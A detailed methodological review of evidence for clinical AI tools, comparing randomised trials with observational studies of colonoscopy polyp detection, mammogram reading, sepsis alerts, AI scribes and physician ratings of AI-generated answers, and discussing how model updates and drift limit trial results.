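Ninety-nine of those 106 pairs concerned drugs, and two concerned medical devices. Drugs suit the method unusually well because pharmacies record the product, dose and date each time they fill a prescription, and because there is often another drug for the same disease whose users make a natural comparison group.

Records rarely show in such detail how a clinical AI tool was used. Insurance records usually won't show that a sepsis alert was running, and hospital records may not show whether the nurse read the alert, which version of the software sent it, or what the doctor would have done without it. Many tools are also used in hospital and take effect within hours, conditions in which RCT-DUPLICATE had some of its worst trouble.

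The bigger problem is that a hospital often switches a tool on for everybody at once, which leaves no untreated patients in the same hospital at the same time. An analyst then has to use earlier patients or other hospitals for comparison, and matching patients on 100 characteristics doesn't correct for whatever else differs between the periods or hospitals. Such data could emulate only a trial that randomises hospitals, and with two hospitals that trial would have a sample size of two.

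With software, unlike drugs, analysts can run the model over old records to find exactly when it would have fired for patients treated before it existed. Both groups then have the same entry rule and starting moment, which would deal with immortal time and with the milder cases that an alert brings to light, but not with the changes over time.

### Finding growths in the bowel

Colonoscopy detection software is the best case in clinical AI for comparing study designs, because many groups have tested it in both trials and observational studies. These studies usually measure the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

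*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises Soleymanjahi and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy in Real-World Clinical Practice* (Wei, Fay and colleagues, 2024) pooled 12 non-randomised studies with 11,660 patients. The trial figure in the table below for GI Genius, a widely studied product, comes from *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, an analysis of 48 trials.

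| | Randomised trials | Non-randomised studies |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an adenoma found, without AI | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| Patients with an adenoma found, with AI | 44.7% | 36.3% |
| Relative detection, all products | 1.21 (1.15 to 1.28) | 1.13 (1.01 to 1.28) |
| Relative detection, GI Genius | 1.15 (1.08 to 1.22) | 0.96 (0.85 to 1.07) |

The contrast is smaller than the percentages suggest. Wei and colleagues calculated 35.8% and 36.3% by adding all the patients together, so one Israeli study with over a third of the patients dominates the result. Their ratio of 1.13 is an average over studies, which gives small studies more weight. The ratios of 1.13 and 1.21 are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. The gap for GI Genius is harder to dismiss, since chance would produce one that large less than 1% of the time, but the comparison includes only four non-randomised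 studies and is the most striking of several.

Here the trials gave more favorable results than the observational studies, though the difference may not be real. People who rank evidence by study design usually worry about the opposite, that observational studies make a tool look better than it is.

Confounding could still be responsible. Ten of the 12 studies compared patients only with earlier ones, so any change in the patients or the workload would count for or against the software. In the Israeli study, detection fell from 35.2% to 30.3% after the software arrived. It is hard to see how boxes on a screen could make doctors miss that many growths, and a shift towards lower-risk patients seems at least as likely. (A loss of unaided skill, which the Polish study raised as a possibility, is another candidate, though it would have to be large to show up with the software on.)

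The populations also differ. Wei and colleagues point out that many of the trials used expert endoscopists and included only patients whose bowels were well prepared. But the software should help experts less, so the difference in expertise can't explain why the trials did better.

How doctors used the software is a more promising explanation. In a trial, endoscopists know that the software is on and that their results are being recorded. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) note in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, a review for NICE, that all the trials of detection software were unblinded and that being watched may have changed how doctors worked. Being watched should improve performance in both groups, but doctors who hope the software will succeed may look harder when it is on. MDedge quotes a similar argument from another meta-analysis,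 of eight non-randomised studies: doctors in routine care are under less pressure to show a benefit and can use the software as they prefer. Given that freedom, some doctors may ignore it.

Trials run in ordinary conditions help to separate the design from the setting.

- *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. Doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with the software and 37.7% without it.
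- *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports 34.5% and 32.9% among 914 patients.
- A trial in 3,213 people with a positive stool test looked for advanced growths and found them in 34.8% and 34.6%, according to HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate*. The adenoma rate didn't differ either.
- Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomised 1,356 people in places where doctors already found many adenomas. Detection with the software was no worse, and it rose significantly only in an exploratory subgroup.

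These trials look much more like the non-randomised studies than like the average trial. The first two are each too small to rule out a 21% gain, and they tested different products, so the software may explain part of the variation. The third is large enough to make a gain of that size in advanced growths very unlikely. Observational results vary too. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* (Ham, Lee and colleagues, 2025) matched patients who had colonoscopies with and without the software over the same months at one Korean hospital, and found an improvement.

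A hospital choosing this software would learn more from knowing who used it in a study, and how skilled they already were, than from knowing whether the study was randomised. The trials remain better evidence that the software can raise detection, but their pooled result is probably too optimistic for a busy clinic. Downes and colleagues found no data from either design on later cancers or deaths, the outcomes that matter most to patients.

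### Reading mammograms

In breast screening the two designs agree better. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, AI software scored each mammogram for risk and sent most of them to a single radiologist and the riskiest to two. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is standard in Europe. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, a ratio of 1.29 (interval 1.09 to 1.51). Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

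PRAIM (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) is an observational study of more than 460,000 women at 12 sites in the German breast screening programme. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI. The software labelled some mammograms as normal and warned radiologists when they were about to pass one it had rated highly suspicious. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without, a ratio of 1.18 (interval 1.06 to 1.31).

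The difference between 1.29 and 1.18 could easily be due to chance. Confounding was a real threat in PRAIM because radiologists could see the "normal" label before choosing a viewer and tended to use the AI viewer for those examinations. Without adjustment, this would have made the AI group look healthier and the software look worse at finding cancer. But the software had scored every mammogram, including those read without it, so Eisemann and colleagues could adjust for its score as well as for which radiologists did the reading. A radiologist who sees only images also has few other clues about a woman's risk, whereas a doctor at the bedside has dozens. These conditions are about as favourable as they get for an observational study of AI, and studies of most hospital tools won't have them.

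The agreement is also looser than it looks from the two ratios. The studies tested different products in women of different ages. In Sweden the software replaced one of the two radiologists for most women, while in Germany both stayed. The true effects could therefore differ by a fair amount, and bias in PRAIM could have made the results look more alike.

Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, are a better sign of whether a programme is missing dangerous ones. In the MASAI trial's results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which met the trial's test for AI being no worse but doesn't establish that it was better. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that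 screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was the same. PRAIM's 2025 report had no figures on interval cancers, so the two studies can't be compared on this outcome.

### Sepsis alerts

For sepsis alerts, the favourable results on deaths come mostly from observational studies. The TREWS and COMPOSER studies both found fewer deaths. *Effect of a sepsis prediction algorithm on patient mortality, length of stay and readmission* (Burdick and colleagues, 2020) reported a much larger drop after nine American hospitals introduced the InSight alert.

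Randomised evaluations are fewer and mostly small. Shimabukuro and colleagues (2017) tested InSight by randomising 142 patients in two intensive care units in San Francisco. Downing, Rolnick and colleagues (2019) tested a rule-based alert on the wards of an American teaching hospital. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested Epic's first sepsis model in an emergency department in Cleveland, where pharmacists also received the alerts.

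| Alert | Comparison | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Observational, prompt confirmation against none | 6,877 | Deaths 3.3 points lower |
| COMPOSER | Before-after | 6,217 | Deaths 1.9 points lower |
| InSight | Before-after | 17,758 | Deaths 39.5% lower, in relative terms |
| InSight | Randomised by patient | 142 | Deaths 9.0% against 21.3% |
| Ward rule (Downing) | Randomised by patient | 1,123 | New antibiotics within three hours 35% against 37%, no difference in deaths |
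| Epic, first version | Randomised by patient | 598 | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours against 3.0, more days alive and out of hospital |
| SCREEN rule | Randomised by ward, stepped-wedge | 60,055 | Deaths 15% lower after adjustment, no lower before it |

InSight is the only alert here with both a trial and an observational study, and both found that it saves many lives. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The trial had 22 deaths, so only a very large effect could have reached statistical significance, and the before-after study had no comparison hospital to show what would have happened without the alert. Employees of the company that made the alert took part in both studies.

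The TREWS result and the trials' results also measure different things. The TREWS study estimated the effect of confirming an alert promptly, while a trial estimates the effect of switching the alert on, including when staff ignore it. Suppose prompt confirmation prevents 3.3 deaths per hundred patients, and staff confirm 60% of alerts in time. Switching the alert on would then prevent about two deaths per hundred, even if the TREWS study had no confounding. If there was confounding, or if early deaths were counted against the unconfirmed group, the true figure would be lower still.

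A trial would need about 4,700 septic patients in each group to detect a fall in deaths from 15% to 13%. None of the three trials that randomised patients was close to that size, so the ward rule's failure to reduce deaths is compatible with the observational results. SCREEN was large enough to be informative, but it tested a simple rule that used no machine learning.

The studies also differ in their patient populations. A ward patient whose nurse checks every few hours has more to gain from an alert than a patient in intensive care, where staff are already watching, yet the largest effect in the table comes from intensive care. That is another reason to suspect luck in the smallest trial. These studies can't show whether trials and observational studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts agree. Finding out would take a trial of TREWS or COMPOSER with several thousand septic patients in each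 group, and an observational analysis of the same alert registered before the trial reported its results.

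## Whether subjective reports are a lower level of evidence

"Experimental" and "observational" describe how people got a tool, while "subjective" describes how the result was measured or who judged it. The three words don't form a scale, because every study can be classified both by how people got the tool and by how the result was measured. A randomized trial, for example, can measure a tool's effect with a questionnaire.

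A trial at the University of Wisconsin randomly assigned 66 clinicians dates to start using an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note (Afshar and Baumann 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). Both main outcomes came from a questionnaire on fulfilment and burnout. Xi (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, rates the trial's evidence "1 (Excellent)". A reader who thought GRASP's A3 level covered anything based on opinion would put the same trial at the bottom.

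Conversely, an observational study can use outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, April 2026) compared clinicians who got a scribe with clinicians who didn't, at five American academic centres. The study is observational because clinicians at four of the five centres decided for themselves whether to have a scribe, but its outcomes all came from computer records.

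### Five kinds of report

"Subjective" also lumps together studies that have little in common.

| Kind of report | What people judge | Can the study hide who had the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Whether a tool they have read about ought to work | Doesn't arise, since nobody in the study used it |
| User survey | Their own experience, in fixed questions | No |
| Interview | Their own experience, in their own words | No |
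| Patient-reported outcome | Their own symptoms or wellbeing | Sometimes, because a patient needn't know that an alert prompted the doctor |
| Expert rating of AI output | A note or an answer in front of them | Usually |

Only the first matches what the 1979 Canadian hierarchy put on its lowest level, and it belongs there as evidence of impact. The other four collect observations, some of which are the best available. For example, a patient's own report is a better guide to whether the pain has gone than any instrument. But whether the tool removed the pain has to be judged against the comparison group.

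### AI scribes, logged and reported

Researchers have studied AI scribes with and without randomisation, using both questionnaires and electronic health record logs, which track how long each clinician spends in each part of the record. Few other clinical AI tools allow such a direct comparison of these methods.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or no scribe for two months. In a Wisconsin trial, clinicians started using a third product, Abridge, in week 1, 7 or 13. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* gives the size of that trial's effect on burnout.

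Three other studies had no randomisation and no comparison group. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed clinicians in six American health systems before and after 30 days of using the Abridge scribe. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (Stults, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used surveys and logs to study the same product at Sutter Health in California. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of the Tandem scribe at Capio, a Swedish healthcare provider, about how long a typical note took with and without it.

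| | From logs | From clinicians' answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Randomised** | Lukac and colleagues: time in notes down 9.5% with Nabla and 1.7% with DAX (the second within chance). Afshar and Baumann: time in notes down about 20 minutes a day | Lukac and colleagues: exhaustion down 0.23 points with Nabla and 0.32 with DAX, on a scale from 0 to 4; clinically significant errors "occasionally". Afshar and Baumann: burnout down 0.44 points, on a scale from 1 to 5 |
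| **Not randomised** | Rotenstein and colleagues: documentation down 16 minutes per 8 scheduled hours. Stults and colleagues: time in notes from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment | Olson and colleagues: burnout from 51.9% to 38.8%. Stults and colleagues: burnout from 42.1% to 35.1% (within chance). Sanmark and colleagues: time per note from 6.7 to 4.7 minutes |

Errors appear in only one cell of the table. A log can't count them, because finding an error requires comparing the note with what the patient and doctor said. The UCLA physicians could report only the errors they noticed, and the ones they missed are presumably still in the records. Afshar and Baumann report a mean accuracy score of 4.44 out of 5 for 7,966 notes. A language model seems to have done the scoring, so it is hard to say whether the result is subjective. The mean also doesn't show how many notes contained a dangerous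 mistake. A blinded clinician's check of a sample of notes against the recordings would be better evidence about errors than a log or a survey.

### Where reported and logged time part

Clinicians' reports and logs both show less time spent writing notes. The Swedish clinicians estimated a saving of 29% per note. In the logs, the fall was about 15% at Sutter, 15.9% in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, which had a control group, and about 10% in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues.

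The sample is a more likely reason for the higher Swedish figure than a better product. Of 1,295 clinicians who had used the scribe, 517 had used it enough to qualify for the survey and 177 answered. They gave both estimates at the same time, so the "before" figure relied on memory. Sanmark and colleagues note that clinicians often overestimate documentation time, by up to a factor of two. If respondents doubled both figures, the 29% would still be right, but the saving would be one minute per note instead of two.

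Sanmark and colleagues also linked each clinician's answers to that clinician's own log. Clinicians who spent a minute longer editing a typical draft reported saving about 0.4 minutes less per note (interval roughly 0 to 0.7). Ease of use was a much stronger predictor. Those who found the scribe easy to use reported saving about four minutes more than those who found it hard, although only about 15 people found it hard. The survey therefore looks less reliable, since people seem to report time savings partly according to how much they like the product.

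The log, however, measured only the time between the first and last edit inside the scribe's window, and it recorded no edits for 138,196 of 376,596 notes. Clinicians might have accepted those notes unchanged, edited them later in the main record, or thrown them away and started again. Accepting a note unchanged would have saved a lot of time and starting again would have saved none, but the researchers couldn't tell which had happened.

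Reports and logs differ most on work after hours. At Sutter, the share of clinicians who said they spent an hour or less a week on notes outside clinic rose from 14.0% to 54.4%, while logged activity outside working hours went from 38.2 to 39.8 minutes. The clinicians' reports may still be accurate, because the survey question was about notes and the log counted all activity in the record, including messages and test results. A doctor who used to write notes until eight and now answers messages until eight would report spending much less time on notes, but the log would show no change. The two results also cover different groups, since 57 clinicians completed both surveys and the log covered 91.

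Other log data suggest the same. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* found no difference in after-hours documentation. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated a saving of 3.1 minutes per 8 scheduled hours, with an interval from 6.8 minutes saved to 0.5 minutes added, though some of their alternative analyses found a significant fall. Clinicians in Olson and colleagues' study reported saving the equivalent of 10.8 minutes per workday.

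The Wisconsin trial shows how much a logged result can depend on the analyst's choices. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the scribe reduced work outside working hours by an average of 30 minutes. Afshar and Baumann found that converting the logs to an eight-hour day had created some extreme values. When they excluded the top 3% of observations, the saving shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. Clinicians in Olson and colleagues' study reported almost exactly this saving for the same product, which may be a coincidence. The saving in note-writing time barely changed when Afshar and Baumann removed its outliers.

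Studies based on logs need a comparison group as much as surveys do. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a rapid review, describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users' time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, while non-users' time in the same setting fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. So 0.3 minutes of the scribe users' 0.5-minute reduction would probably have happened without the scribes.

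Confounding can affect logs too. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study by Preiksaitis and colleagues (2026) in which documentation took 28% less time with a scribe. But doctors had used it for only 11.2% of eligible patients, mostly less urgent ones who didn't need an interpreter. Those notes would probably have been quicker to write even without a scribe. A questionnaire in a randomised trial may well be better evidence than that log of whether a scribe helps.

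Researchers can also time the work themselves instead of relying on memory or logs. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* did this with simulated visits. Documentation took up 36.3% of the visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, but the visits as a whole weren't significantly shorter. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* reports a study in which observers timed 169 real consultations. The study covered only nine clinicians, and studies of this kind are usually small because observers have to be paid to time the work in person.

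### Burnout has no log

Burnout is a state of exhaustion and detachment from work that only the person who has it can observe directly. A hospital can count late nights, sick days and resignations, but these are causes or consequences of burnout. A doctor who goes home at five and dreads the next morning is burned out, even if a log of work hours looks normal. Researchers also rely on self-report to validate burnout questionnaires. Olson and colleagues, for example, used a single question that other researchers had validated against a longer questionnaire.

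If self-reported outcomes automatically meant a low level of evidence, no study could ever provide good evidence about burnout, pain, nausea or depression. That would be a strange result for a system meant to help hospitals choose tools, since relief from exhaustion is a large part of what they hope to get from an AI scribe.

Time saved is a poor substitute for clinicians' own reports of their workload. In the UCLA trial, DAX users saved little or no logged time, but they reported at least as much relief as Nabla users did. Their task load fell by 39.9 points on a 400-point scale, compared with 31.7 for Nabla users. Rebecca Mishuris, the *JAMA* study's senior author, doubts that such modest savings fully explain the changes in burnout (Mass General Brigham, *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*).

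Perhaps a scribe mainly relieves doctors of having to remember everything while they talk. At Sutter, the share of clinicians who felt able to give patients their undivided attention rose from 57.9% to 93.0%. Or perhaps physicians who were pleased to get new software answered every question more cheerfully. The UCLA results fit both explanations. (The difference in logged time between the two products is itself at the edge of what chance would produce, so it would be unwise to build much on it.)

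Randomisation helps with self-reported outcomes as it does with deaths, provided the analysis uses it. Afshar and Baumann report that the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Those percentages match 37 of 66 people and 23 of 65, so they seem to compare everyone at the start with everyone at the end, which doesn't use the randomisation. The 0.44-point fall in the table is the trial's own estimate, which also uses data from clinicians who were still waiting for the scribe. Rethinking Clinical Trials describes the result as a 20% reduction in burnout, which could refer to either figure. Professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, rose by 0.14 points, but its p-value of 0.04 missed the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the investigators had set because they were testing two outcomes.

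### Does it matter that people know?

Doctors know whether software is writing their notes, so studies of AI scribes cannot blind them. If that knowledge makes them report better results, every survey of scribe users will be too favourable, including those in randomised trials.

In a 2008 *BMJ* study, Wood and colleagues looked for this effect across medicine by comparing blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatments, using 146 meta-analyses that covered 1,346 trials. For subjective outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.75 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.93), meaning that odds ratios were about 25% more favourable to the treatment in unblinded trials. For objective outcomes such as death, the ratio was 1.01 (0.92 to 1.10), or almost no difference.

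A bias of that size would make a scribe that had no effect on burnout appear to cut the share of burned-out clinicians from 50% to about 43%. In Olson and colleagues' survey, it would account for a fall from 51.9% to about 45%, just over half of the reported improvement.

The MetaBLIND study, published by Moustgaard and colleagues in the same journal in 2020, found no clear average effect of blinding. It covered 142 meta-analyses with 1,153 trials and analysed the blinding of patients, clinicians and outcome assessors separately. When patients reported their own outcomes, the ratio for unblinded patients was 0.91 (interval 0.61 to 1.34). When outcome assessors had to use judgement, the ratio for unblinded assessors was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18).

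The two studies don't really conflict on patients' own reports, because the MetaBLIND interval includes both Wood and colleagues' 0.75 and a substantial bias in the opposite direction. They do conflict on assessors, where 0.75 lies well outside the MetaBLIND interval. Wood and colleagues compared trials by whether they were double-blind, which mixes several kinds of blinding, and some of the effect they found may have come from other weaknesses of the unblinded trials.

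Blinding may also matter less than people think. But researchers don't choose at random which trials to blind, so both studies are observational and open to confounding. Patients in a blinded trial can sometimes guess their treatment from its side effects, which would make the results of blinded and unblinded trials more similar. Opposite biases may also have cancelled out, as they may have in the average for observational studies.

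Neither study gives a figure for the bias when clinicians rate their own workload with new software, so the details of each survey are a better guide to how large it is likely to be. In Olson and colleagues' study, the vendor sent the questionnaires in five of the six health systems, the answers weren't anonymous, and the follow-up questions began "With Abridge". All the participants had volunteered, and only 272 of the 451 completed both surveys. If the rest had started at the same level of burnout and not improved, the 13-point fall would be about 8 points. However, the researchers registered their analysis in advance, and the two who carried it out had no ties to the vendor.

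Larger surveys don't solve this. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports on a survey of 1,430 clinicians in two health systems. At one of them, Mass General Brigham, burnout fell from 52.6% to 30.7% after 84 days. The hospital announced the results under the title *Ambient documentation technologies reduce physician burnout*, but surveying users before and after can't establish that the technology caused the drop. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the prediction intervals for burnout include no effect, so a hospital that introduced a scribe might see no improvement.

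Investigators can't hide the scribe, but the UCLA trial suggests they can partly control for enthusiasm about new software by giving the comparison group a different scribe. A difference in burnout between the two groups would then be harder to attribute to that enthusiasm. This comparison shows which scribe is better, but not whether either is better than none.

### Doctors rating AI answers

Expert ratings can avoid the blinding problem because the rater judges a text and doesn't need to know where it came from. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American physicians to compare answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models. Physicians saw two answers to a question from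 their own specialty, side by side, in random order and with identical formatting. In the main analysis, they saw no citations.

Each system's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, so zero means it won as many as it lost. These are the scores for accuracy.

| | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
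| When its answer was longer | +35.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | +6.1 |
| When its answer was shorter | +17.2 | −23.2 | −20.9 | −25.5 |
| Raters with an OpenEvidence account | +33.8 | −21.4 | −5.8 | −4.4 |
| Raters without one | +22.6 | −16.2 | −3.6 | −4.6 |

(The last four rows also include comparisons in which physicians could see citations, which is why OpenEvidence's scores with and without an account average more than 24.7.)

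Longer answers clearly tended to get higher ratings. Every system was rated more accurate when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5, whose answers were shorter in 83.4% of comparisons, came last. A longer answer may be more complete, but it also has more room for mistakes, so it's harder to see why it should be more accurate. The raters were probably rewarding length to some extent. Feng and colleagues randomised which systems a physician compared but not how long the answers were, so they can't separate the effect of length from that of content. An experiment could separate the two by trimming the same answer to different lengths.

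OpenEvidence's lead was about 11 points larger among physician raters who had an account with it, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. They may have recognised its style, or signed up because they like such answers. But OpenEvidence also won among physicians without an account, and when its answers were shorter, so neither having an account nor answer length explains its whole lead.

The choice of raters and questions is a bigger worry. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the respondents, although the authors had no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, 1.2% completed the evaluation. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users. When Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, the lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1 points.

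They also discuss a study by Vishwanath and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in the same month, that found the opposite. In that study, general-purpose models beat specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, on several measures. Its questions came from an institution's ChatGPT system, and its 12 raters were all from one institution. So each kind of product did best on questions from its own kind of user. But the studies also differed in other ways, such as whether raters compared answers or scored them one at a time, so the source of the questions may not be the whole explanation.

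Raters also disagreed more than the reported agreement of 74% to 77% suggests, because Feng and colleagues counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within one step on a five-point scale. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five qualities and 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify. OpenEvidence had its largest lead on the quality of each answer's sources, but physicians who saw no citations also had to rate this, and it isn't obvious what they were judging.

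Even so, this was a randomised, blinded comparison with a planned analysis, which is more than most observational studies of clinical AI have. It would make no sense to group it with an expert panel's general impression of a product. However, it measured only what doctors think of the answers, and no patient was treated on the basis of them.

### What only users can report

Logs can show that people aren't using a tool, but rarely why. In the emergency department study by Preiksaitis and colleagues, a tenth of the scribe's users accounted for 70.5% of the visits in which anyone used it. The others might have disliked the notes, forgotten about the software or worried about asking patients for consent. Each problem needs a different solution, and researchers have to ask users to find out which ones apply.

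Clinicians' written comments at Sutter gave reasons of this kind. One complained of having to go from the phone to the scribe and then to the main record. Another dictated the assessment and plan with separate software because the scribe had no dictation mode, which the scribe's logs wouldn't show. A specialist who needed a neurological examination never used the physical examination part of the note. That complaint may help explain why 33 of 38 primary care clinicians said the scribe had made work more satisfying, compared with only 4 of 11 medical specialists.

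In Sweden, conversations with users revealed that different things had happened to the unedited notes, which the log had recorded only as zeros. In Wisconsin, patients described clinicians who looked at the computer less and explained things more clearly. Researchers would probably not have thought to measure some of these things before hearing about them, and a single credible report is enough to show that a problem exists.

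A single report can't show how common the problem is, or whether the tool caused it. The Wisconsin team invited 856 patients for interviews and spoke to 20, who were probably more interested in the scribe than most. It also interviewed ten clinicians, who used the scribe for most or nearly all of their visits. These clinicians described after-hours work as "rare" once they had the scribe, which was much more favorable than what the trial's own logs showed.

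People who give up on a tool are the hardest to hear from, though they have the most to say about why it fails. Sutter wanted to keep 100 clinicians in its scribe pilot, so it reassigned the licences of those who withdrew or hardly used the scribe. The published survey results cover only clinicians who answered both before and after, so those who gave up were the least likely to be included.

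## Whether a trial result holds for software that changes

A drug's formula stays the same for as long as it is on sale, so a good trial of it can stay useful for decades, but the developer of a clinical AI tool can replace its model overnight. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional randomised trials are "ill-suited" to such tools because the trials have a fixed design, take a long time and can't accommodate algorithms that evolve. If they are right, the results of even a perfect trial may apply to a version of the tool that is no longer available.

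### Genin and Grote's critique

In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, the philosophers Genin and Grote (2021) accept that an unbiased estimate of a tool's average effect requires random allocation, but they worry about biases that arise after allocation. They had only seven completed trials to discuss, most of which involved very few doctors.

When a trial randomises only a few doctors, its groups can differ in experience. If three senior and three junior doctors are randomly divided into two groups of three, the seniors can't be split evenly, and there is a one in ten chance that all three will be in the same group. Genin and Grote cite a study in which AI helped less experienced dermatologists a lot and experienced ones only a little. They would rather randomise each pairing of doctor and patient, so that every doctor works both with and without the tool.

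Later trials have partly addressed this by recruiting more clinicians, as in Kenya, where 103 clinical officers took part. With randomised pairs, habits learned with the tool would also carry over to patients seen without it, so Agweyu and colleagues decided against switching officers back and forth.

Another worry is that doctors without the tool may work harder to beat it, which Genin and Grote call a John Henry effect. In a colonoscopy trial, Pu Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent this with a sham AI that drew boxes around bubbles and faeces. An observer pointed out the boxes from either system with a laser, so the endoscopist couldn't tell which one was running. Genin and Grote object that the false alerts distracted the comparison group, which would make the real software look better than it is. They suggest that a human expert in another room produce the comparison group's alerts,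 and that a third group get none.

Doctors may also be unusually attentive or sceptical while a tool is new. Genin and Grote propose running longer trials and tracking how the effect changes. This makes sense for a fixed tool, but a longer trial gives the developer more time to replace the model.

When Google Health tried its eye-disease software in 11 Thai clinics, the software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, and staff asked those patients to come back another day. If such patients dropped out of a trial, the AI group could be left with too many patients from well-equipped clinics. Genin and Grote therefore recommend including an intention-to-treat analysis.

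Genin and Grote's last main argument is that investigators should measure patients' health as well as the tool's accuracy, and find out how the tool changed doctors' decisions, partly by observing staff at work.

Most of these problems affect observational studies too, and Genin and Grote's paper offers a remedy for nearly all of them, so it is more useful as a guide to running trials than as an argument against them. It also doesn't address Fosset and colleagues' objection, since Genin and Grote say they haven't discussed systems that keep changing after training.

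### Updates, drift and local use

A trial result can stop applying when the tool changes. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) treats any substantive change to the underlying language model, its instructions or the documents it searches as a new version, which each hospital should validate again before using it on patients. The product's name does not reliably show whether the tool has changed. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) note that vendors of AI systems that grade clinical text may update the model and keep the name.

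The patients or the data can also change while the software stays the same, which is called drift. Suppose the imagined sepsis alert catches 60% of sepsis cases and also fires for 10% of other patients. If 5% of patients have sepsis, about 24% of the pages are for septic patients. If the hospital opens a ward for routine surgery and the share with sepsis falls to 2.5%, only about 13% of the pages are for septic patients, and nurses get about twice as many false alarms for each true one.

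Finally, the same version of a tool may work well in one hospital and badly in another because staff use it differently. This is an example of Cartwright's point that a result found in one setting may not hold elsewhere.

Of the reasons a trial result might not hold, only updates are specific to software. Antibiotics also become less effective as bacteria grow resistant, and the results of an operation depend on the surgeon, but trials are still considered suitable for both.

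### Two randomised studies of AI Consult

The language-model tool tested in Kenya, AI Consult, runs on an OpenAI model and belongs to Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. It shows serious concerns as a red warning that the officer must acknowledge.

OpenAI paid for the first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, and wrote it with Penda. They called it a quality improvement study, but Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to get the tool. The roll-out ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians selected by OpenAI then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

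The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). They also saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. The follow-up calls showed no clear difference in how patients felt, but they covered fewer than 40% of visits.

This study also shows how much results can depend on local management. In February, clinicians had training but no coaching, and treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic and told clinicians how their response to red warnings compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among clinicians whose warnings Penda recorded but didn't display.

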